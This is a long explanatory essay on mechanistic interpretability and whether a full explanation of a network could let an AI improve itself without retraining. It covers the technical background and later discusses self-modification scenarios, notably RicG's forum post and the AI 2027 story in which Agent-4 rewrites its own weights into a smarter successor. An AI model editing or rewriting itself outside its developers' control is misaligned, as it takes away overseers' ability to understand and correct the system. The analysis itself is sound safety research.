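# Whether mature interpretability would open a faster route to AI self-improvement

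## Trained networks, and what interpretability tries to recover from them

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations its weights carry out. Much of the research aims to make AI systems safer or easier to control, but explaining how a system works could also help improve it. Some people expect that an AI system with a good enough explanation of its own workings could upgrade itself through targeted changes, much faster than anyone could train a successor. Others doubt this, largely because AI has advanced a long way with little explanation of how its networks work.

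Developers design the training process but not the specific abilities it produces. In almost all cases, they don't understand the mechanisms underlying those abilities, according to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025).

### Weights, activations and training

A neural network is a long calculation, mostly multiplication and addition. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by. A large language model has billions of them. Training sets their values, which then stay the same for every input. The activations are the intermediate results of the calculation, and they change with the input.

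Gradient descent is the procedure that sets the weights. It needs a single number, the loss, that measures how wrong the network's output was. For a language model the loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the token (a word or piece of a word) that actually came next. Calculus then supplies, for each weight w, the rate at which the loss would rise if w rose slightly, and the procedure moves w a small step the other way:

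new w = w − η × (rate of change of the loss with respect to w)

where η, the learning rate, fixes the size of the step. Take a network with one weight, whose output is w times the input. The input is 2, the right answer is 6, and w starts at 1. The output is 2, so the squared error is 16, and its rate of change with respect to w is −16. With η = 0.05 the new weight is 1.8, the output becomes 3.6 and the squared error drops to 5.76. A real run does this to billions of weights at once, over and over. Nothing in the procedure leaves a note of what any weight is for.

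Pretraining is the long first stage, in which developers start from random weights and run gradient descent over an enormous body of text. Post-training trains the resulting model further, either on worked examples (fine-tuning) or by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that scores highly. Retraining means training a new model from random weights.

Pretraining can take far more time and computing power than post-training. For the openly documented model in *Olmo 3* (2025), pretraining took about 47 days, most of them on 1,024 GPUs (the processors that do the arithmetic), and post-training took about nine. The developers ran each post-training stage several times to find good settings, because there was little theory to guide the choice. The gap is wider in *EngGPT2* (2026), where roughly 235,000 of 250,000 GPU-hours went into pretraining and about 4,000 into post-training.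 Two projects don't establish a general ratio, and a laboratory that relies heavily on reinforcement learning could have quite a different split. Targeted changes are supposed to avoid the computation needed for retraining, but post-training already avoids most of it, so a targeted change has to improve on post-training as well.

### Inside a transformer layer

Nearly all of the work described here concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. That vector then runs through the whole network, and each layer adds something to it. A layer has two parts, attention and a multilayer perceptron or MLP, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write its work in two lines (leaving out a rescaling step):

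h′ = h + Attention(h)

next h = h′ + MLP(h′)

Researchers call the running vector the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the original token vector plus everything that earlier layers have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) treats it as a communication channel. A part of the network "reads" by multiplying the running vector by a matrix, and "writes" by adding its result back in. This addition makes the network easier to explain, because a sum can be split into its terms.

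Attention moves information from one token's vector to another's. A layer contains several attention heads that work in parallel. From each token's vector, a head computes a query, a key and a value, all shorter vectors. To update a given token, the head multiplies that token's query with the key of each token up to and including itself (a dot product, scaled down by a constant), which yields one score s per token. A high score means a good match. The softmax function then turns the scores into shares:

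share of token i = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ))

Researchers call these shares "attention weights", an unfortunate name because they are activations. Suppose the head is updating the third token of a three-token text and the scores are 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which total 11.11, so the shares are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The head mixes the three values in those proportions and writes the mixture into the third token's running vector. If a given entry is 4 in the first value, 0 in the second and −2 in the third, that entry of the mixture is 2.48.

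The shares always sum to one, whatever the scores. If all three scores are −50, a poor match everywhere, each token still gets a third. A head therefore always has to attend to something. Elhage and colleagues observed that in their small models, heads with no match put their attention on some default token, often the first one, whose value vector is small, so the heads write very little.

The MLP works on each token's vector separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, sets negative results to zero (or applies a smoother version of that rule), and multiplies by a second matrix. The numbers between the two multiplications are the neurons. MLPs hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's weights, and in 2021 Elhage and colleagues had far less success understanding them than understanding attention. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a score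 for every token in its vocabulary, and another softmax turns those scores into probabilities for the next token.

### Features and superposition

Looking for meaning in single neurons sometimes works, but it usually fails in language models, where one neuron responds to several things with no evident connection. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic.

The field has mostly moved to features instead. A feature is a pattern in the activations that stands for a concept, such as a property of the input. Barez and colleagues add the causal condition that the pattern must predict the presence of the concept and that changing the pattern must change the behaviour that goes with the concept. In the simplest picture, each feature is a direction, and the activation vector is a sum of these directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present. The definition of a feature is not fully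 settled. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions and chose to treat a feature as a property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. They conceded that this definition is slightly circular.

One reason a network might spread its features across neurons is that it has more features than neurons. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with n. A network that tolerates some overlap between features can use those directions, which is called superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example small enough to check by hand.

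Two features that are each either on (1) or off (0) can be stored in a single number h, equal to the first minus the second. The value read back for the first feature is h, or zero if h is negative. For the second, it is −h, or zero if −h is negative. When at most one feature is on, both values are correct. When both are on, h is zero, so both are read as off. If each feature is independently on for one input in a hundred, this error occurs on one input in ten thousand, which is a reasonable tradeoff for fitting two features into one number. The method depends on the features being rare. If each were on for half of all inputs, it would fail on a quarter of them.

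Elhage, Hume and colleagues showed that training finds such arrangements unprompted. They trained tiny networks to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network kept all five and arranged their directions as a pentagon. The same researchers warned that it was very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks, where nobody hands you a list of the true features. (Polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition, either. Rotate two perpendicular features by 45 degrees and both neurons respond to both features, though the features don't overlap at all.)

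Superposition complicates editing a network because changing one feature can also change others. If five features are arranged as a regular pentagon in two dimensions, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so a push of one unit along one feature also produces a change of about 0.31 units along each neighbour. Spaces with thousands of dimensions have much more room, but they also hold many more features.

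### A circuit, step by step

A circuit is a set of connected parts that together carry out an identifiable computation. The best-known example is the induction head, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues found in transformers with two layers of attention and no MLPs. It uses two attention heads to complete repeated patterns. If the text so far is A B C A, it raises the probability that B comes next. Induction heads later inspired some new designs.

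The head in the first layer is a "previous-token head". At every position, it puts nearly all its attention on the previous token and copies that token's identity into the current position's running vector. The vector at position 2 then contains both "B" and "preceded by A".

The second-layer head is the induction head. It computes its query from the current token, here the A at position 4, and its keys from the previous-token head's output. The query for A therefore matches the key at position 2, which contains "preceded by A".

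| Position | Token | Written by the previous-token head | Attention from position 4 in the second layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | nothing useful | near 0 |
| 2 | B | "preceded by A" | near 1 |
| 3 | C | "preceded by B" | near 0 |
| 4 | A | "preceded by C" | near 0 |

With a score of 8 at position 2 and 0 elsewhere, softmax gives position 2 a share of 0.999. The value the induction head reads there carries the token's identity, B. The head writes this into the running vector at position 4, in a direction that raises B's score in the final output.

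The circuit needs two layers because the induction head's keys depend on information that an earlier head has written. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) note in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* that one layer can be enough in theory, if the vectors grow exponentially longer. The rule also works whatever A and B are. When Elhage and colleagues fed their model random tokens, repeated three times, the heads still found the right places, which rules out a memorised table of common word pairs. In a simplified version of the task, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* that only three dimensions of the space of possible weights account for the circuit's appearance during training.

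It is less clear how much the circuit explains in larger models. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, proposed that induction heads are responsible for most in-context learning, meaning a model's improvement at prediction as it gets further into a text. When they switched heads off in small models, the ability shrank, but they acknowledged that their evidence for large models was mainly correlational. Later evidence is mixed. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers gave language models artificial token sequences to predict. With the induction heads switched off, models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, and a 3-billion-parameter model did much worse but stayed above chance. Switching off the same number of other heads had little effect. But Aoyama and colleagues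 cite a finding that a different set of heads does the kind of in-context learning in which a model picks up a task from a few examples. Researchers can therefore explain very well how the field's best-known circuit copies, but they still disagree about what that copying contributes to the model's abilities.

### Three levels of understanding

People claim to "understand" a part of a network on very different evidence, and for self-improvement the differences matter.

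The weakest claim is a label, where a researcher names a neuron, feature or head after a concept because it is active when that concept is present. An accurate label can still be useless for changing the network's behavior, because a network can contain information it never uses. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of language models that encode grammatical properties irrelevant to the task they were trained on.

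A causal account of a behaviour goes further by identifying the parts that produce it and supporting that claim with interventions, such as switching off induction heads. Such an experiment shows that a part matters but not necessarily what it does, and the rest of the network can make the result harder to interpret. When researchers disable attention heads, later components partly compensate, by an amount that varies between inputs. Hu and colleagues therefore want researchers to state the operation they think a part performs, then derive what a given disturbance should change and what it should leave unchanged.

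Mature interpretability is that demand extended to the whole network: an explanation complete and accurate enough to predict what a change to the weights will do before anyone tries it. It resembles the top rung of a six-step scale by Shi and colleagues, where an account has to predict the results of interventions that it was not fitted to. (Sharkey and colleagues set a looser standard. For them, understanding can also mean using knowledge of the mechanisms to reach a practical goal, and better network design is among their examples.)

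The induction head shows how much the last two differ. If someone alters the first-layer head so that it writes the identity of the token *two* places back, then on A B C A the query for A matches position 3, and the model should predict C instead of B. That prediction follows from the circuit alone, with no experiment. The edit's effect on the model's performance on ordinary text depends on every other part that reads what the first head writes, and the account of the circuit does not describe those parts. Current explanations of large models are far from covering them.

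A complete explanation can also be too large for a person to use. Elhage and colleagues could write out everything that a one-layer attention-only model does, but one of the resulting tables has about 2.5 billion entries. They compared this to understanding a large database, where the algorithm is no longer a mystery but there is far too much content for anyone to hold in mind. An AI system might be able to handle that much content. But if an explanation is as big as the network, using it to predict the effect of an edit could take as much computation as making the edit and running the model, in which case the explanation would save no time.

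## The argument that understanding could replace retraining

Spelled out, the argument for a faster route to self-improvement has five premises:

1. The AI, or the people who run it, can explain its network accurately enough to predict what a change to the weights will do.
2. The explanation reveals parts that could work better, and how.
3. The AI can make those changes directly, in the network it already has.
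4. It can check cheaply that a change helped and that nothing else broke.
5. The improved AI finds the next change sooner than it found the last.

The first four would give developers a cheaper way to improve a model. The fifth would make the improvement accelerate.

Each can fail while the others hold. A complete explanation might reveal that every part already does its job about as well as the hardware allows. An AI might find a flaw in a circuit, but if hundreds of other parts have adapted to that flaw, repairing it could make the whole network worse until further training readjusts them. Checking a change is also difficult, because an AI that has changed how it reasons needs a test that can distinguish better reasoning from reasoning that merely scores well. *Levels of AI Self-Improvement* lists testing and the measurement of intelligence among the intrinsic difficulties of recursive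 self-improvement, in which a system also gets better at improving itself.

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2015) gives an example of how the fifth premise can fail. He imagines a compiler that makes programs run faster, applied to its own source code. In his illustrative figures, the first pass makes the compiler 20% more efficient, the second adds 3%, and after a few more passes no further gains are possible. The first two passes make it about 24% more efficient in total, however quickly one follows the other. Finding changes sooner is therefore not enough, because later changes must also bring worthwhile gains. Yampolskiy responds that a truly recursive system, unlike the compiler, could replace its original algorithm with a completely different one.

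### From better machines to rewritten source code

The idea that AI self-improvement could accelerate is much older than the idea of interpreting a neural network. I. J. Good, a British statistician, argued in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that outdid people at every intellectual activity would design better machines than people can, and those would design better ones still. Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who did much to spread the idea, opens his *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* with Good's paper. Good's argument doesn't require the machine to understand itself, because the machine could design a successor from scratch, as human engineers do.

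Later writers made self-knowledge central to self-improvement. Self-Aware Systems (2007), the AI researcher Steve Omohundro's company, defined a self-improving system as one that understands its own behaviour at a very deep level. Such a system has models of its program, programming language, hardware and the logic it reasons with, and it can change every part of itself.

Yudkowsky held a similar view. In *Recursive Self-Improvement* (2008), he expected that a process good at developing other processes would either stall or run away ("foom") once it was applied to itself. He thought it very unlikely to proceed at anything like a human pace. One of his examples was an AI writing a better algorithm for storing and retrieving its memories. Readers asked what "better" would mean if the new algorithm stored more but retrieved it less well. Yudkowsky answered that the AI would know what job the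 code did and which other tasks depended on it. Without that insight, he conceded, the AI would find it harder to rewrite itself, and human programmers would probably have to push it along.

The Gödel machine, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, is an extreme answer to the problem of checking a change. It is a theoretical design. The machine starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its own program, what it knows of its environment and the reward it should maximise. While it does its ordinary work, it also searches systematically through possible proofs, and it rewrites itself only after proving that

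expected reward if it makes the change now > expected reward if it keeps searching

The right-hand side includes changes the system might find later, so a proof shows that making the change now is better than both doing nothing and waiting for a better change.

This guarantee is so strong that it rules out most of what engineers do. For many useful changes, a machine could not find a proof in reasonable time, and Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that some true statements about the machine cannot be proved from its axioms. Language models face a more basic obstacle, because nobody can write down axioms that imply a given change to the weights will make the model better at chemistry.

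Yudkowsky and Schmidhuber both imagined an AI whose intelligence is in its program, so that reading the code would show how it thinks. A language model's source code mostly describes an architecture and a training procedure, while its abilities are in the weights. If the model rewrites that code, it has designed a new model, which someone then has to train. To rewrite itself as Yudkowsky imagined, it would first have to recover something like source code from its weights.

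Some predictions of fast self-improvement don't depend on interpretability. *DL towards the unaligned Recursive Self-Optimization attractor* (2021) contains a forecast that networks will learn to adjust their own architecture and learning procedure while they run. They would then not need to read papers or rewrite code, and interpretability would fail because the networks would change faster than anyone could study them. The forecaster later described this as something of a worst case, but the idea that an AI could improve itself quickly without ever understanding how is at least coherent.

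### The May 2023 post

*AGI-Automated Interpretability is Suicide* (RicG, 2023), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, sets out the full argument as it applies to neural networks. OpenAI had just used GPT-4 to write explanations of neurons in the much smaller GPT-2, and RicG asked what would happen if a far more capable AI studied its own network this way. In this scenario, the AI writes down the algorithms its network carries out, replaces parts of the network with them, and then improves the code. It needs its own weights and "pen and paper", but not the supercomputer that trained it. RicG meant this as a warning and wanted laboratories to forbid AI systems from examining their own weights.

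The post comes with a list of eight assumptions, which is more than most such scenarios offer. Three of them are about danger: that an AI's abilities will outgrow the training meant to keep it safe, that explaining one AI won't teach anyone much about making it safe, and that powerful AI will be widespread before people solve interpretability or alignment. The other five concern speed:

- Someone can convert a neural network into algorithms.
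- Algorithms are easier to reason about than weights.
- Intelligence can go much higher than deep learning alone can take it.
- The recovered algorithms run efficiently enough on available hardware.
- Improvements can set off further improvements, with "k>1".

The k presumably comes from nuclear physics, where it measures how many further fissions each fission causes. At k = 0.5, each improvement leads to another half its size, and the chain adds up to twice the first improvement. At k = 0.9 it adds up to ten times the first, and at 1 or above it has no limit.

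In RicG's scenario, the AI could leave the parts it couldn't explain as neural networks and edit the rest. But none of the eight assumptions concerns testing. An AI with only pen and paper would have to check each change by reasoning about it, so the scenario depends heavily on the explanation being right.

RicG called the assumption about hardware "maybe my shakiest hypothesis", since graphics processors are extremely good at multiplying matrices. If a chip performs the steps of matrix multiplication 100 times faster than those of ordinary branching code, a part rewritten as branching code must use less than a hundredth as many steps to save time.

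In the comments, RicG defended converting networks to code with the example of a small transformer that researchers had trained to do modular addition (addition on a clock face). They worked out its method, which was very roundabout, whereas a few machine instructions do the same job faster and more precisely. This is good evidence that a network can be an inefficient way to compute something, but people knew how to write those instructions before anyone trained the network. Nobody has a short program for writing poems about theorems, another of RicG's examples, so researchers would have to derive one from an explanation of a network that writes them.

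One commenter, who had worked with neural networks for a couple of decades, thought that arithmetic was a special case and that planning was a better test. The basic code for a tree search, which explores possible sequences of moves, is only a few lines long. The search is powerful because large trained networks make good guesses about which branches to explore. The commenter expected no compact algorithm to replace these networks, because the problem is hard and the networks aren't solving it wastefully. Networks can also keep learning, which fixed code can't do. On this view, RicG had found another route to self-improvement, but it was uncertain how good that route was.

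RicG replied that steel bones would be better than ordinary ones, but evolution can't produce them because no series of small, useful changes leads to them. Gradient descent also moves in small steps, so a designer might find algorithms that training never reaches. This is a reason to think better algorithms could exist, but it doesn't show how explaining the existing network would lead to them. The two mainly disagreed about how much of thinking resembles arithmetic, and neither had a measurement of this.

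Another commenter questioned whether a network could interpret itself. If superposition gives a network more features than neurons, explaining those features seems to require a larger network, which would in turn need an even larger one to explain it. RicG replied that circuits seem modular enough for an AI to work through them piece by piece.

### Self-understanding in *AI 2027*

The same idea appears in *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a forecast written as a story about a fictional company. In one of its two endings, in November 2027, an AI called Agent-4 comes to understand its own circuits and untangles them, as a programmer would tidy messy code. The result is Agent-5, which is partly a neural network and partly a conventional program, because Agent-4 has rewritten many of the weights as "readable (albeit very long and arcane) code". Agent-5 is smarter than Agent-4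 and also cheaper and faster to run. This ending relies on the assumption that RicG trusted least.

In the story, self-understanding is a product of very fast progress. It may well add to the speed, but it doesn't start the process. By September 2027, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 already make a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week through ordinary research, limited mainly by computing power for experiments. Interpretability has contributed little up to this point. The company's researchers can find some of the circuits that the earlier Agent-3 uses to retrieve knowledge, but explaining Agent-4 circuit by circuit is too hard even for Agent-3.

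Kokotajlo and colleagues presented *AI 2027* as no more than a best guess, and a story can't be evidence that the step is possible. They considered everything after 2026 much less grounded than what came before, and thought it plausible that the events of 2027 would happen up to five times slower or faster. They later clarified that 2027 had been their single most likely year for such AI, and that their median dates were somewhat later. In an earlier passage of the story, Agent-5 has a substantially different architecture from Agent-4, so even within the story it is unclear how much of the gain comes from rewriting the old weights rather than designing something new.

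### Direct editing, rewriting and redesign

An AI could use an explanation of itself in several ways. Direct editing changes the weights or activations of a trained model. Rewriting replaces part of the model with ordinary code or with weights set by hand. Redesign changes the architecture or training of the next model, so it doesn't avoid retraining.

If an AI found that the induction head copied too weakly, for example, it could edit the head directly by multiplying its output by 1.2. It could also replace the head with a few lines of code that search the text for the last occurrence of the current token and return the token that followed it. Or it could leave the head alone and design the next model with built-in access from each token to the one before it, so that training wouldn't need to build that half of the circuit.

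| What the argument needs | Direct editing | Rewriting | Redesign |
|---|---|---|---|
| An explanation | Of the edited part and everything that depends on it | Of everything the replaced part does | A partial one may be enough |
| A part that could be better | Yes | Yes, and a replacement that runs efficiently | Yes, or at least a promising idea |
| Changes to the existing network | Yes | Yes | No |
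| Cheap checking | Yes | Yes | Small trial models help, but the full test is a training run |
| The next change comes sooner | Only for acceleration | Only for acceleration | Only for acceleration, with a training run in every cycle |

Rewriting a part requires the most complete explanation of it. The few lines of search code would copy exact repeats perfectly, but a real head might also respond to near-repeats, or do something unrelated on other inputs. The model would lose whatever the code left out. A direct edit keeps most of the original behaviour, so the person making it can know less about the part itself, but still needs to know just as much about the parts that read from it.

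Redesign requires the least understanding, because a researcher can take a hint from a half-understood circuit, build it into a small model and see whether the loss falls. But redesign can't replace retraining, because the new model still has to be trained. A better architecture that came out of interpretability would be good evidence that explanations can point to improvements, but it wouldn't show whether an AI could make those improvements to itself in place.

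Direct editing and rewriting also have to beat post-training. An AI gains nothing by spending a month explaining a circuit to fix it if a day of fine-tuning would also fix it.

### Weaker claims, and whether to publish

Much of the concern that interpretability could advance AI capabilities doesn't depend on an AI editing itself. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, made a more modest claim in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (Soares, 2023). He guessed that the field was not yet close to insights that would significantly improve AI systems. But if it succeeded well enough to matter for safety, he expected researchers to stumble on serious capability gains first. They could use those gains in the ordinary way, by training better models. His argument therefore needs only the first two premises, and only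 in part. Soares also supported interpretability research and wanted the field to grow.

Chris Olah, one of the founders of this kind of research, saw the same possibility as partly a benefit. Hubinger (2019) reports his views in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, but cautions that the wording is Hubinger's own interpretation. Olah hoped for "deliberate design", in which researchers improve models by working out why they behave as they do, instead of trying many techniques and keeping whatever scores well. He compared current practice to building bridges by piling up wood, where people who have only seen that method may not realise what could go wrong with a bigger bridge. He accepted that interpretability probably speeds up progress in capabilities if deliberate design can beat automated methods such as architecture search, but he expected the gain in safety to outweigh this.

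Olah was also unusually optimistic that full explanations are possible. He imagined a reverse compiler that turns a network into code people can understand, perhaps as long as the Linux kernel. Stronger image models seemed to him to contain clearer concepts than weaker ones, and he expected that trend to continue up to roughly human-level AI. Beyond that, he thought the concepts would stay crisp but become alien to people. The argument for rapid self-improvement begins at about that level, so an AI might have to do the explaining with little human help. Hubinger suspected that networks would become harder to understand only for unaided human readers, and that a person with strong AI assistance might keep up.

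If interpretability can improve AI systems, publishing it helps everyone who builds them, including those with little interest in safety. *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, by Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan (April 2023), pointed to two recent capability papers that cited the work on induction heads as a core motivation. McKernon and Shovelain (2023), who discuss that post in *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research*, summarise its advice as sharing some findings only with selected people and groups. In favour of publishing, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda had compiled a long list of ways the research could make AI safer, and other researchers can't build on findings they never see. A commenter on Soares's post added that interpretability depends on software tools, which improve because thousands of people use and complain about them, so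 secrecy would hinder it more than it would hinder work on a single theoretical insight. McKernon and Shovelain wanted researchers to weigh each project separately. They thought that a very detailed analysis of one small network was unlikely to help anyone build stronger AI, and that explanations written for people were much safer than explanations an AI could use on itself.

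## How much of a network can be explained today

Researchers score an explanation by acting on it. They replace part of a network with whatever the explanation claims that part does, run the altered network, and see how much of its performance survives. The usual score is

share recovered = (baseline loss − loss with the explanation in place) / (baseline loss − original loss)

where the baseline is the loss after researchers have disabled the part altogether. An explanation that does no better than disabling the part scores 0%, and one that does as well as the original network scores 100%. (It isn't a true percentage. A bad enough explanation can score below zero, and the score can also exceed 100%.)

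### Causal scrubbing and the induction head

Causal scrubbing tests claims that some information doesn't matter to a model. Researchers run the model on one text and, wherever their hypothesis treats information as irrelevant, replace the activations with those from another text chosen at random. If the information is irrelevant, the loss should not change.

Researchers tried this on two induction heads in a two-layer, attention-only transformer with eight heads per layer. They used only texts ending in a token after which induction tends to help. The model's loss on these texts was 0.160, and it rose to 0.213 when the induction heads received a different text chosen at random. The explanation therefore had to account for the difference of 0.053.

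The first hypothesis was the standard account of the circuit, split into claims about the induction head's query (only the current token matters), its key (only the previous-token head) and its value (only the copied token). Tested separately, these claims recovered 51%, 79% and 90% of the difference. Tested together, they recovered 35%, about the product of the three, because errors that looked tolerable separately compounded.

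The researchers then loosened the hypothesis in stages:

| Hypothesis | Share recovered |
|---|---|
| Standard account | 35% |
| Also uses the other first-layer heads, but only through their average attention to nearby tokens | 62% |
| Also lets queries and keys depend on the last three tokens | 76% |
| Also lets the previous-token head, and heads that attend to copies of the current token, run normally for queries and keys | 91% |
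| As in the 76% version, but for queries treats the copy-seeking heads as if they attended only to the current token | 86% |

The 91% version scores best but is less specific, because it allows several heads to do whatever they normally do. The researchers were unhappy with that and moved on to the more specific 86% version. Their headline figure for a refined hypothesis was 89%. The hypothesis that everything matters scores 100% and explains nothing, so a score means little unless we also know how specific the hypothesis is.

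The standard account was right about the main route, but even in this tiny model the heads also used several other routes. So in the earlier example, where someone alters the previous-token head and predicts what the model copies, the prediction would probably get the direction of the change right but not its size.

### Sparse autoencoders

Causal scrubbing needs someone to propose a hypothesis. In a large model, researchers first need a list of features to build hypotheses from, and since about 2023 they have mostly obtained it with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that learns to copy activation vectors while using only a few numbers at a time. For an activation vector x it computes

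z = TopK(W_enc(x − b))

x̂ = W_dec z + b

W_enc and W_dec are matrices, and b is an offset. TopK keeps the k largest numbers and sets the rest to zero. Training minimises the squared distance between the original and the copy, ‖x − x̂‖². The vector z is much longer than x, with one entry for each candidate feature, and the matching column of W_dec is that feature's direction. The copy is therefore a sum of a few directions, each scaled by its entry in z, which is the form that superposition suggests activations take.

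Instead of TopK, an older version of the autoencoder sets negative entries to zero and adds a penalty to the loss, λ times the sum of the strengths, to keep most of them at zero. The penalty also weakens features that should be on. If a single feature has a true strength of 4 and the autoencoder assigns it a strength of z, training minimises (4 − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = 4 − λ/2. With λ = 1, z is 3.5. TopK avoids this because it limits the number of active features without penalising their strength.

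Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI trained an autoencoder with 16 million candidate features on activations from GPT-4 (*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, 2024). When they ran GPT-4 with its activations replaced by the autoencoder's reconstructions, the autoencoder recovered 98.2% of the loss by the usual measure. The baseline for that measure sets the activations to zero, which wrecks the model. If, to use invented numbers, the original loss were 2 and the wrecked model's loss were 12, recovering 98.2% would mean a loss of 2.18, and a rise of 0.18 can still be a lot for a language model.

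Gao and colleagues therefore preferred to ask how much pretraining compute a model needs to reach the same loss. They found that it needs 10% of the compute OpenAI used to pretrain GPT-4. By this measure, leaving out the part of the activations that the autoencoder missed was equivalent to cutting pretraining compute by 90%.

Even that overstates how much is understood. The copies replaced the activations at only one layer, five-sixths of the way through the network, and the other layers ran as normal. The substitution also uses the features' exact strengths, so it doesn't require anyone to know what the features mean. A person's description of a feature is much less precise. Gao and colleagues cite a feature that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but an explanation that covered every "stop" still got a high score. They also point out that an autoencoder of unlimited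 size could copy perfectly with one active feature at a time, by giving every possible activation its own feature, and nobody would learn anything from it.

Bigger autoencoders reproduce a model's activations more accurately. But larger models in the GPT-4 family needed bigger autoencoders to reach the same error, and the error fell more slowly with autoencoder size for these models. The trend fit best when it included a minimum error that remains at any autoencoder size. One possible reason is that some of the activation is noise with no structure to find. If so, part of the lost performance may not reflect missing knowledge.

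### Circuit tracing

A list of features doesn't explain how one leads to another. Anthropic's method for tracing these links, called circuit tracing, starts by building a substitute for the network's MLPs. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses a "cross-layer transcoder", which resembles a sparse autoencoder but learns to predict the MLPs' output instead of reproducing its own input. Each feature reads from the running vector at one layer and can contribute to the predicted MLP output at that layer and all later ones.

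Ameisen and colleagues put a transcoder with 10 million features into an 18-layer language model. The altered model's top choice for the next token matched the original's on 50% of a varied set of prompts. The test included only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so the figure for ordinary text would presumably be higher. However, the transcoder did not replace the original model's attention.

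To study one prompt, researchers hold the attention patterns fixed and add a correction wherever the substitute is wrong. The substitute's outputs then match the original network's exactly, and the researchers can graph which features contributed to which. The corrections appear in the graph as "error nodes", which nobody can interpret.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the model used Texas as an intermediate step, although the graph also contained a direct path from Dallas to Austin.

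Lindsey and colleagues estimated that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, they thought they had captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. In 2025, Anthropic reported that understanding the circuits took a few hours of human work even for prompts of a few dozen words, though AI systems may take over some of it.

Ameisen and colleagues score each graph by how much of its influence passes through features rather than coming from error nodes. The more lenient score, completeness, gives partial credit for each step, while the replacement score counts only influence that runs from the input to the output entirely through features. One of their example graphs has a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. People can't read a full graph, which may have millions of connections, so the researchers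 remove the weakest parts. For one prompt about an acronym, completeness was 0.87 for a graph with 236 nodes and 0.58 for one with 27.

Holding attention patterns fixed leaves a bigger gap than those scores suggest. Given a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later stops after "Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph attributes this to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show why the model attended to it. Finding that earlier word is the entire function of an induction head. So the method can trace a chain of facts through a commercial model but misses the circuit that researchers understood best in a toy model. It also fails on multiple-choice questions, where the graph leads back to the correct option without showing how the model identified it as correct.

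The substitute can also get the right answer through a different calculation from the network's. Researchers have tested cross-layer transcoders on a toy Boolean logic network whose true circuit they knew. The transcoders sometimes replaced a multi-step calculation with a sum of one-step calculations, which the training pressure to use few features encouraged. The outputs matched, but anyone using that explanation to edit the network would have looked for the steps in the wrong place.

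### Sparser networks and a readable workspace

All these methods try to untangle a network after training. In late 2025, a team at OpenAI instead trained small transformers to be less tangled from the start. They forced nearly all the weights to be zero, so each neuron connected to only a few others. For simple tasks, such as closing a Python string with the matching quotation mark, the team could cut the network down to a circuit small enough to follow connection by connection. On average, these circuits were about sixteen times smaller than those from ordinary networks with a similar loss.

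The team estimated that weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of the same ability, and had trouble keeping the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. To understand itself this way, an AI would first have to train a sparse version of itself, which would take far more compute than ordinary retraining.

Anthropic's work from July 2026 is more encouraging for the self-improvement argument. It suggests that the part of a network most involved in deliberate reasoning may be small and comparatively easy to read. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces the "Jacobian lens", which finds, for each token in the vocabulary, a direction in the activations that makes the model more likely to produce that token now or later. The researchers work out how a small change to the running vector h at a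 given layer would change the final vector, and average this over a thousand prompts to get a matrix J. Then

token scores = softmax(W_U · norm(J h))

where norm is a rescaling step and W_U is the matrix that the model itself uses to turn its final vector into token scores. Sorting the scores gives a short list of words that the activation disposes the model to use.

The researchers call activations built from a few of these directions the J-space. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, about 25 of the directions were meaningfully active at once, and they accounted for at most 10% of the variation in the activations. Their influence on the model's answers was much larger than that share suggests. In one experiment, the researchers asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and tried to change its answer by swapping one concept for another. Swapping only the J-space part of a concept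 put the new answer among the model's top five on 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the rest, which made up about 93% of the concept's variation.

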